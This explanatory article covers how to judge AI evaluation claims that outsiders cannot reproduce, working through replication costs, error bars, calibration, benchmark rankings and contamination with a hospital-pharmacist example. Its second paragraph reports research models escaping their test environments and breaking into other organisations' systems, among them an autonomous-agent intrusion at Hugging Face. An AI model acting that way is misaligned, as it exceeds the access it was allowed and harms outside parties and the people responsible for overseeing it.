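# How to check whether an AI system's answers can be trusted when its results cannot be independently reproduced

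## Why outsiders cannot simply repeat an AI result

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish figures for how well those systems answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. In most sciences, people believe a published figure partly because another laboratory could repeat the work and check the result. Other laboratories usually can't do this for the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier systems, because few organisations can afford to build one and those that can tend to keep the details private.

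In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an August 2026 editorial in *Science*, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz wrote that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. Holz was referring to security incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which research models reached beyond their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Holz gave the companies credit for reporting the incidents, but wrote that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. That is slightly too strong for one of the cases. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected the intrusion into its own systems and announced it on July 16, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Hugging Face's statement described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but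 the public didn't learn whose agents were responsible until OpenAI said so five days later. OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the agents.

### What a result consists of

Suppose a company announces that its new assistant answered 90 of 100 questions about drug interactions correctly, and a hospital pharmacist wants to know how much to rely on it.

The assistant is built around a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that the company set by training. The weights do nothing by themselves. In an interview with Max Planck Forschung (2026), Professor Gummadi also distinguishes a model, which is inactive on its own, from the computing environment around it. During a test, the software around the model is called the *harness*. It consists of the prompts, the tools (such as a drug database), the memory, and the rules for when to retry and when to stop.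 The model, software, settings and safeguards together make up the *system*. The score of 90 measures the whole system, and the same weights might have scored 80 in a different harness.

The 100 questions are a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare many systems. *Elicitation* is the work testers do to get a system's best performance, for instance by rewording the prompts or allowing more working time. A company that spent a month on elicitation and a pharmacist who just typed in the questions could get quite different scores, even if neither made a mistake.

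The pharmacist has *black-box access*, which means being able to ask the model questions and read its answers. Someone with *white-box access* can also see the model's internal workings. When a developer does not release the weights, the model is *closed*, and most outsiders get black-box access at best.

The score of 90 out of 100 is evidence of how often the system is right on this kind of question. The hospital pharmacist has to decide whether to trust a single answer about a single patient. Even a reliable assistant will sometimes give a dangerous answer, and an unreliable one may give an answer that the pharmacist can confirm in a reference book within a minute. Repeating the company's test would provide more evidence about the system, but the pharmacist can look up the answer without knowing anything about the assistant.

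### Four ways to repeat it

An outsider who doubts the 90 could try to repeat the company's work at four different depths.

| What the outsider repeats | What it takes | What a matching result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training the system | Training data, code, the full recipe, a great many chips | Whether the questions were a good test in the first place |
| Running the same weights | A copy of the weights, hardware, the harness | Whether the model had met the questions in training |
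| Running the same test through a paid interface | An account, money, the prompts and the scoring rule | Whether the system behind the interface is the one the company tested |
| Re-scoring saved outputs | The outputs and the answer key | Whether the outputs came from that system, and which runs the company left out |

The most obvious reason ordinary outsiders cannot retrain a frontier AI system is cost. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations. Research leading up to the final run adds to the cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing at about $5 billion, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for released models.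 The rest went on experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned what worked could skip much of that exploration. Secrecy therefore makes replication more expensive, because outsiders who don't know the methods would have to pay for the exploration too.

AI companies mostly keep secret how they build their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and found that training data and computing power were among the subjects they disclose least about.

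Results from small models are easier for outsiders to repeat. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model trained for no more than $5,090. It distinguishes *open-weight* releases, which provide the finished weights, from *open-recipe* releases, which also provide the code, the data or a way to reconstruct it, and enough detail to rebuild the model. OLMo, a family of research models, is an example of an open-recipe release. Even a complete recipe doesn't yield an exact copy. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) gives readers what they need to retrain its small models, each of which takes ten or eleven hours to train on one graphics processor, but warns that results will differ in their last digits from one device to another.

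Running the same weights is far easier, provided the developer has released them. Anyone with enough hardware can download the file, keep it unchanged, and ask the model the 100 questions today and again next year, with full control of the settings. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba are among the companies that release weights, though Wan and colleagues found all three fairly opaque in other respects. Some releases are only partial. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides recipes and evaluation outputs for two groups of models, but only one group, 16 models in all, was cleared for the release of its weights. Anyone who wants to run one of the other 48 models has to train it first.

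Most outsiders therefore test closed models through a paid interface, which lets a program send questions to the company's computers and collect the answers. Anyone with an account can put the pharmacist's questions to the assistant this way, but this may not repeat the company's own test, because the company may not have published its prompts or scoring code. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations.

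The interface may also lack settings that the tester needs. *Temperature* controls how much a model's word choices can vary from the most likely ones, and the *seed* is a number that fixes the random part of those choices. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's platform at that time let the researchers set neither. Without that control, the same question may get a different answer on the next run. The researchers also left out one OpenAI model because a single query cost about $1.50. At that price, asking the 100 drug questions once would cost $150, and asking them twenty times to see how much the score varies would cost $3,000.

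Developers also update models without changing their names, and they withdraw old versions, after which no customer can run the system that produced the published score. They may also serve customers a compressed copy of the weights, which is cheaper to run but can answer a little differently. The transparency index gives companies credit for publishing a change log, a policy on retiring versions and the degree of compression, all of which an outsider would want when trying to repeat a test.

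Outsiders cannot query a model that its developer never releases, so they depend on what the company publishes or on testers it has let in. The main way round this is a third-party audit, in which an independent organisation assesses a developer using information that is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) aims to make these audits more rigorous. Companies have a respectable reason to limit access. The Royal United Services Institute, a think tank in London, warns that every new route into a model is also an opportunity for theft or tampering, according to a Croatian trade-press report, Bug's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*.

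Re-scoring saved outputs requires no access to the model and hardly any money. The pharmacist could mark the assistant's 100 saved answers in an afternoon, and might decide that the company had marked too generously and the score should have been 84 rather than 90. Readers of *Language, Not Code Abstraction* can recompute all its statistics from the released results in minutes on an ordinary processor. Outsiders can do the same for a closed or unreleased system, but only if the developer publishes the outputs.

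### Few systems, built for different jobs

Outsiders cannot check a frontier AI system against another of the same make, as a chemist who distrusts a thermometer can. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Very few organisations can spend that much, and Cyron and Jitsev observe in *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open, frontier models* that the leading ones come from the United States and China.

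Existing AI systems are built for different kinds of work. General assistants take questions on almost any subject. Coding agents edit files and run programs in a loop until a task is finished, so their test results depend heavily on the harness. Scientific models can be much narrower. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes general language models, which learn from trillions of words, alongside AlphaFold, which learns from biological databases to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence. AlphaFold could not answer the pharmacist's questions, because it takes protein sequences as input.

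The same model can also behave differently for different customers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) explains that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it set up the public version to refuse worrying cybersecurity requests but allowed them from users it had vetted. An unvetted researcher who repeats a published cybersecurity test may therefore record refusals as failures on tasks the model could have done. The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested the model and its safeguards, because it could not properly verify the safeguards in the final launch configuration.

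### Can anyone refute a claim about a closed model?

In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that some claims about large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, are not scientific. Mossel's target is the claim that an LLM has reasoned its way to new science, when it might have retrieved somebody's existing work and passed it on without credit. Mossel starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be refutable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be false. Refuting a reported experiment, Mossel says, requires enough disclosure for other people to repeat it.

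Mossel describes several obstacles to checking an AI discovery. Outsiders cannot search the training data, so they cannot rule out that the discovery was already there, perhaps in another language or formulation. Because developers keep updating their models, even the original team may be unable to get the result again with a complete transcript. Reports of discoveries generally come without the transcript, which would show how much the human supplied in the prompts. They also tend to omit failed attempts, though knowing about 500 failures would change how a reader judges one success.

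To remedy this, Mossel proposes publishing the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model with its weights, and the complete log of prompts and responses. The log is the easiest to supply, and the data probably matter most. According to Mossel, no major commercial language model comes with its training data, though IBM's Granite family is an exception. IBM also scored highest on the transparency index, with 95 points out of 100 against an average of about 40.

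People who have never had access to a model can still check some of its outputs. Jake Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) cites an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can download those proofs and verify them in minutes.

*Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes an AI result that is simple to check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if the Jacobian determinant of a map built from polynomials, a quantity computed from the map's derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. A reader can check a proposed counterexample without Claude by computing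 the determinant, confirming that it is a nonzero constant, and then confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing could undo the map.

A correct proof is correct wherever it came from, so a reader can trust the answer even when it comes from a closed model. But Mossel's complaint is about the claim that the system worked out something new by reasoning, and checking the proof doesn't settle that. A reader can confirm every line of the Jacobian counterexample and still not know how much Alpöge contributed or how many attempts failed. Hammersley adds that Alpöge, as an employee, had access to Anthropic's most advanced models and tools, so an outside mathematician might not be able to repeat the search.

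Mossel's step from "nobody can repeat it" to "nobody can refute it" seems too quick for more ordinary claims. Suppose a company says that its assistant gets nine in ten drug questions right, and a pharmacist writes 100 new questions of the same kind, of which the assistant gets only 50 right. That is strong evidence against the claim, and the pharmacist did not need to see any training data to get it. Mossel comes close to granting this in suggesting that researchers compare how models do on older and on newly derived knowledge. Testing with new questions is possible only while the company still offers the system it made the claim about.

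Most answers are also much harder to check than a polynomial map. Taylor, who runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs and so has a stake in the matter, says that verification works in mathematics but lags in engineering, biotechnology and defence. Many of the pharmacist's questions are hard to check. If the reference books don't cover a patient's particular combination of drugs, no proof-checker can certify the assistant's answer, and the pharmacist has to rely in large part on how often the system has been right before.

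## What a test score says about the next answer

Suppose the company behind the pharmacist's assistant runs a longer test, and the assistant gets 400 of 500 questions right. For the pharmacist to conclude that the assistant has about an 80% chance of being right on the next question, that question must resemble those on the test, the system must not have changed since the test, and the testers must have marked the answers correctly.

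The assumption that the next question resembles the test questions is probably the one that fails most often, because a score averages over easy and hard questions. In *The Verification Tax*, Jason Wang (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an older open-weight model from Meta, on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model got 84% right overall, but 95% in high-school biology and only 57% in high-school mathematics. Anyone who relied on the 84% for a mathematics question would have been far too confident. The pharmacist may have a similar problem, because pharmacists already know the answers to easy questions and so are likely to ask the assistant harder ones than the average test question.

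The system may also have changed since the test, through an update or because the hospital has connected the assistant to a different drug database. In either case, the 80% is evidence about a system similar to the one the pharmacist is using, but not identical to it.

Marking can go wrong without the final percentage showing it. In one of Jason Wang's runs, another Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, got none of 701 questions right on WinoGrande, a benchmark with two possible answers to each question. Guessing would have got about half right. It seems much more likely that the software misread the model's answers than that the model was wrong every time.

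Testers often have a second language model mark the answers, which adds another source of error. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that the usual margins of error in two applications were 53–70% smaller than they should have been, because they ignored the effects of which model was the judge and how its instructions were worded. Adding more questions shrinks the margin of error but doesn't remove the judge's bias, so testers become more confident in a wrong score.

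### How precise the 80% is

Even if all three assumptions hold, the 500 questions are only a sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a vast, unseen pool of similar questions. Another draw would have given a slightly different score. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lands from the one the system would get on the whole pool. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

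standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. For 80% on 500 questions it comes to 1.8 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval, here from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Suppose a second assistant scores 83% on a test of the same length, 3 points more than the first. Its standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 3-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about 2. Two equally good assistants would show a gap at least this large about one time in five.

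If both assistants answered the same 500 questions, though, the pharmacist can do better by looking at the questions one at a time.

| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right** | 385 | 15 |
| **Assistant wrong** | 30 | 70 |

The assistants had the same result on 455 questions, so only the other 45 help show which is better. The rival won 30 of those and lost 15. If the two were equally good, each of the 45 questions would be like a coin toss, and the difference between wins and losses would have a standard deviation of √45, or about 6.7. The actual difference is 15, so z is about 2.2. Tossing 45 fair coins would give a split at least this uneven less than 4% of the time.

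Paired comparison works here because the two assistants mostly get the same questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, two systems with these scores would disagree on about 150 questions, and a lead of 15 could easily be due to chance.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by about 11 points to count as different in an unpaired comparison, and 8 in a paired one. Because models' answers also vary from run to run, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough if testers use a paired comparison and average over many answers to each problem.

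A paired comparison needs the result for every question, so when a company publishes only a percentage, outsiders are limited to the weaker unpaired comparison. Jason Wang had to rely on published scores when he made 64 comparisons between older leading models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. He judged 23% of them too close to call or marginal, including all three on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions. Question-by-question results might have separated some of these models. Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences along with the scores, and some benchmarks already make this possible. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found public results for each task from 135 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks.

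The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent of one another. Qiu tested what happens when they aren't, using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much a small mathematics model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set had ten variants from each of ten templates. The formula gave margins of about the same width in both cases, so with ten templates its 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

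The textbook correction multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (V − 1)ρ. V is the number of questions from each template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. With ten variants per template, the multiplier is about 7.7, so the 100 questions give only about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones. Miller found a similar effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. A test with 500 questions about only 20 drugs could be much less precise than it looks.

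### How many clean trials it takes to show that errors are rare

Suppose a hospital will accept no more than one wrong answer in 1,000, and the assistant answers all 100 test questions correctly. The standard error formula then gives √(1 × 0/100), or zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the assistant makes no mistakes. Qiu cites Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who show that confidence intervals based on this formula are unreliable for tests of a few hundred questions or fewer.

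A test with no mistakes limits how high the assistant's true error rate could plausibly be. If the assistant is wrong a fraction e of the time, its chance of getting n questions right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 100 right answers out of 100, the assistant could still be wrong about 3% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row. If the assistant makes one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and establishing the same limit takes about 4,700 questions.

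Asking 3,000 questions would cost only $4,500, even at $1.50 a query, the price of the expensive OpenAI model in the previous section. But somebody has to write 3,000 different drug questions and establish the right answer to each, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes a question. The answer key must also be more reliable than the assistant. If one in 1,000 of the key's answers is wrong, the hospital can't tell whether the assistant meets its standard without investigating every mismatch.

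### Whether to believe a stated confidence

A separate confidence figure for each answer would help the pharmacist more. Some systems can provide one, either by stating how sure they are or through the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. *Calibration* is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers that a well-calibrated assistant gives with 90% confidence are right, so the pharmacist can check only the less certain ones in the reference books.

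A perfectly calibrated assistant can still be no help in choosing which answers to check. For example, it could attach 80% confidence to every answer and get 80% of them right.

Testers commonly measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Suppose an assistant gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gap is 10 points in the first band and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error is 6 points.

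Jason Wang worked out how precisely anyone can measure this number. The best achievable error is proportional to

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where ε is the system's error rate, m is the number of test questions with known answers, and L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for ordinary accuracy. Calibration is harder to measure because the tester needs enough questions in every band. Chance differences also look like miscalibration, since a gap counts against the system in either direction.

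With L set to 1, the formula gives about 7 points for the assistant's 500-question test, so the test is too coarse to detect the 6-point error in the example. For MMLU, with 14,000 questions and an error rate of 15%, it gives 2.2 points, while differences in accuracy become detectable at about 0.6 points. These figures are rough because the theorem establishes only how the error scales, and Wang sets the unknown constant to 1.

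Wang calls the result a "verification tax" and sums it up by saying that better models are harder to audit. In the formula, a lower error rate makes the measurement more precise, so a better model is harder to audit only if the tester's acceptable margin of error shrinks along with the error rate. A hospital could reasonably require this, because a calibration error of 2 points matters little in an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time but a great deal in one that is wrong 2% of the time. If the margin shrinks in proportion to the error rate ε, the number of questions needed grows as 1/ε², so the better assistant needs 100 times as many.

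Wang also finds a threshold where m × ε is about 1, which is when the test is just long enough for the tester to expect one error. On a shorter test, nobody can detect miscalibration about as large as the error rate. Suppose an assistant claims to be wrong once in 1,000 answers but is wrong twice in 1,000. It would have a 37% chance of answering 500 questions without a mistake, compared with 61% if the claim were true, so a perfect score would barely help the tester tell which error rate is right. Much larger miscalibration is easy to detect. If the assistant claimed 99.9% confidence and was wrong half the time, ten questions would almost certainly be enough to reveal it.

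Another of Wang's theorems shows that a system's calibration can't be reliably measured without an answer key. Wang imagines two worlds that differ only in which answers are true. The system receives the same questions in both and gives the same answers with the same confidence, but that confidence matches its accuracy in one world and is badly off in the other. Any method that uses only the system's inputs and outputs must give the same result in both worlds, so in one of them it is wrong by at least 50 points. Asking the system whether its confidence is justified therefore provides no information about its calibration. Asking it the same question ten times and counting how often its answers agree doesn't help either, unless somebody knows some of the right answers.

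Wang extends this to a second model acting as judge, however capable. That seems too strong in practice, because the theorem is about the worst case. A judge model trained on pharmacology texts has in effect learned an imperfect answer key, and can flag answers that contradict it.

Wang's experiments with real models add little support. On MMLU, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, so confidence helped show which answers were right. But in most cases, confidence had no significant relationship with how far off the confidence figures were. The abstract gives the share of such cases as 80%, and the main text gives 89%. However, the published p-values imply that some of these tests compared as few as three confidence bands, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

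Testers can reduce the error by using the system's confidence to choose which questions to mark, instead of marking questions as they come. Wang proves that the error then shrinks as √(ε/m), which gives about 2 points for the 500-question test, again with the constant set to 1.

All these rates assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes smoothly. The proof for the cube-root formula also assumes that enough of the system's confidence scores lie close to its average accuracy. It leaves a small logarithmic gap between the proven limit and the best known method. A database lookup can change an answer abruptly, which breaks the smoothness assumption. If the pharmacist's assistant consults a drug database, the formula gives no usable figure for the system as a whole.

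### Chance agreement among a few systems

Companies and researchers sometimes defend a benchmark by showing that it ranks systems in the same order as some real task does. With only a few systems, the match can easily be a coincidence. Three systems can finish in six orders, so two unrelated tests will rank them identically one time in six. With five systems, the chance falls to one in 120.

Comparing results with many benchmarks makes a coincidental match more likely. Suppose a hospital ranks three assistants by their performance on its wards, then compares that ranking with the rankings from ten unrelated benchmarks. The chance that at least one benchmark produces exactly the same ranking is 84%. With five assistants, it would be about 8%.

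These odds are calculated as if the systems were unrelated, but many share a developer, training data or an earlier model, and related systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) compared 23 open-weight models from six families on common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that ought to require common sense, such as recognising sarcasm. To test whether the benchmarks helped predict how an unfamiliar family would perform on the tasks, they fitted their predictions on five families and tested them on the sixth, rotating through the families. The benchmarks consistently improved predictions for only a few tasks, most clearly one about people's mistaken beliefs and one about which events are physically possible. They were poor predictors of how well models recognised sarcasm. Gevers and Daelemans call these results descriptive because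 they had only six families to compare.

Two tests can also agree because newer systems tend to do better on almost everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a public leaderboard of 548 model configurations, only 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A single underlying factor accounted for most of what the benchmarks had in common, and release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. A benchmark can therefore match a real-world ranking simply because both put the newest systems first. Such a match doesn't help a hospital choose between two assistants released in the same month. Zhu recommends comparing systems from the same period.

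In *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reasoning about cell biology, the agreement between the multiple-choice and open-answer versions depended heavily on which models were compared. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.94 across eleven models, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.21 among the four proprietary models. The 0.94 may largely reflect the mix of weak and strong models, since almost any two tests will agree on which models are weak and which are strong. Four models are also too few for the 0.21 to be reliable.

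*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested how well ten models forecast the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, such as introducing an AI voice agent. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on forecasts of 33 real organisational changes. Using 33 cases makes each model's real-world score more precise, but the comparison between rankings still rests on ten models. Both tasks test forecasting, and Siddiqui and Perera say the comparison doesn't estimate what a bank would gain by following a model's recommended plan.

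A claim that a benchmark predicts real performance would be much stronger if it held for many systems released at about the same time by unrelated developers. There may be too few such systems at the frontier to test this. Even a correlation across many systems would not show that the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named after.

### What NIST recommends

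*New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises AI 800-3, NIST's February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluations. The publication recommends that testers state which of two quantities they are reporting. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do across the wider set of similar questions, which is what the pharmacist wants to know.

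The simple standard error formula suits generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on new questions of the same kind. It gives margins that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's questions are fixed and sampling them adds no uncertainty. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even though the evidence is too weak to say which would do better on new questions.

NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It uses the results of many systems to estimate how capable each system is and how hard each question is. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and on GPQA Diamond it gave narrower margins for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did. The method needs more assumptions, but testers can check some of them against the data. NIST wants testers to choose a statistical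 model openly and disclose what it assumes.

A companion document, the draft AI 800-2, covers how to run the tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, NIST tells testers in the draft to report standard errors or confidence intervals and not to make claims beyond what the benchmark covers.

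NIST's analysis also shows that the same score can reflect different kinds of unreliability. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' answers were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more from one question to another. A model that gets a table problem wrong is therefore more likely to get it wrong again when asked a second time, so repeating a question is more useful for detecting uncertainty on the logic task.

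Users may not be able to tell which questions are hard for a system. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty the question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. The pharmacist could be wrong to trust the assistant's answer just because the question looks easy.

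## Shared benchmarks as a common yardstick

Testers can compare AI systems on a shared benchmark without rebuilding them or seeing inside them. The comparison requires only each system's answers to the same questions, so a closed model and an open-weight one can go in the same table.

Suppose a group of hospitals builds a benchmark for assistants like the pharmacist's. The hospitals first choose the *construct*, the ability they want to measure. It could be knowing which drugs interact, or it could be giving safe advice about a real patient, which also requires noticing when the patient's notes leave something out. Pharmacists then write the questions, and other pharmacists answer them without seeing the answer key, so the hospitals can rewrite or drop any question they disagree on.

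The hospitals keep the answers off the internet, because developers collect training data there. They fix the scoring rule in advance, including awkward cases such as whether "avoid this combination" earns the mark when the key says "halve the dose". One organisation runs every system with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. If each developer tested its own system, a better harness could be mistaken for a better model.

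### Rankings hold up better than scores

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that researchers tune their models to the test and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. He defends benchmarks as a way to rank models, because the better model on one dataset is usually the better model on a similar one, even though each model's accuracy can change a lot between the two.

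The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers competed on throughout the 2010s. Many of them came to suspect that their models had become fitted to those particular test images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this by collecting new images, following the original procedure as closely as possible. On one new test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. On another, made up of images that human labellers agreed about more often, the eleven best models lost less than a point each, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. This second comparison counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses. The size of the fall therefore depended heavily on how the researchers picked the images, but the ranking hardly changed.

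Hardt also describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. They retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch and got the same ranking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of error rates on other images, but that the rankings support a more modest conclusion about which models are better.

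Language models are a harder case. The ImageNet competitors generally trained on the same images, whereas language models train on different and mostly secret data, so a worse model may simply have prepared better for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 fairly small open-weight models on 24 benchmarks. They measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed with Kendall's τ:

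τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only slightly more, at 0.55. When the researchers first gave every model the same training for each test, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

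Rankings that combine many tests also depend on which models and questions are included. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports an experiment that repeatedly drew 1,000-question tests from a large pool, in which changing the mix of questions was enough to reverse some comparisons between models. A hospital can put some trust in a ranking if the benchmark's questions resemble its own in kind and proportion, but much less in an overall ranking.

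A ranking also doesn't show whether the top assistant is good enough. If the best of three assistants gives dangerous advice one time in ten, the pharmacist shouldn't rely on any of them. To judge that, the hospital needs the absolute score, which Hardt does not defend.

### What the questions measure

The score and the ranking are of little use if the benchmark lacks construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Almost all had at least one weakness. The team drew up eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, as an example.

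| Recommendation | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
| Measure that and nothing else | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can itself trip up a model |
| Choose representative questions | 12.3% used only material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% used some |
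| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took some material from earlier benchmarks |
| Prepare for contamination | GSM8K needed a reserve of unpublished questions, and contamination has probably raised scores on it |
| Use statistics to compare models | Only 16.0% reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | GSM8K's creators did not |
| Justify the test's validity | 53.4% offered some evidence |

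Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because the experts had to make judgement calls. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses many of the tests that AI companies write for themselves.

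A sound test can still be used to support an inflated claim. In *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) discuss GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that people with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. (GPQA Diamond, from the previous section, is a subset of it.) They think a high score mostly supports the claim that a system can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claiming the same ability across all specialised sciences would require evidence from other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and from questions without multiple-choice options. They find little support for claiming that the system has general graduate-level reasoning, because GPQA includes no reasoning tasks from outside science and nobody has shown that its scores correlate with performance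 on such tasks.

The pharmacist can apply the same test to a company's announcement by asking whether what the company tested matches what it claims. A high score on questions about pairs of drugs would support a claim about pairs of drugs, but it wouldn't show that the assistant can manage a patient who takes nine drugs.

Researchers can also check whether a test measures what its name says. Two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and they should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another. This may be because some models are better at nearly everything, which the study did not adjust for. Either way, when a company reports high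 scores for both reasoning and knowledge, the two may largely reflect the same thing.

Desai and colleagues found a more worrying example in BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that just reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a higher score may show only that the new model reasons better.

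Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they were labeled as testing the same thing, such as refusing harmful requests. This could mean that some of the benchmarks are bad, or that "safety" covers several different things. Benchmarks with the same answer format tended to agree more than benchmarks on the same subject, especially when another language model graded the answers.

### Questions the system has already seen

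A student who has seen the exam paper may get full marks without understanding the subject. Contamination, where an AI system has been trained on the test questions, can give it the same advantage. *CoEval* (2026) trained a very small open-weight model on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them. The model then scored 100% on those questions, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, GPT-4o mini scored higher, with 81% to the small model's 74%.

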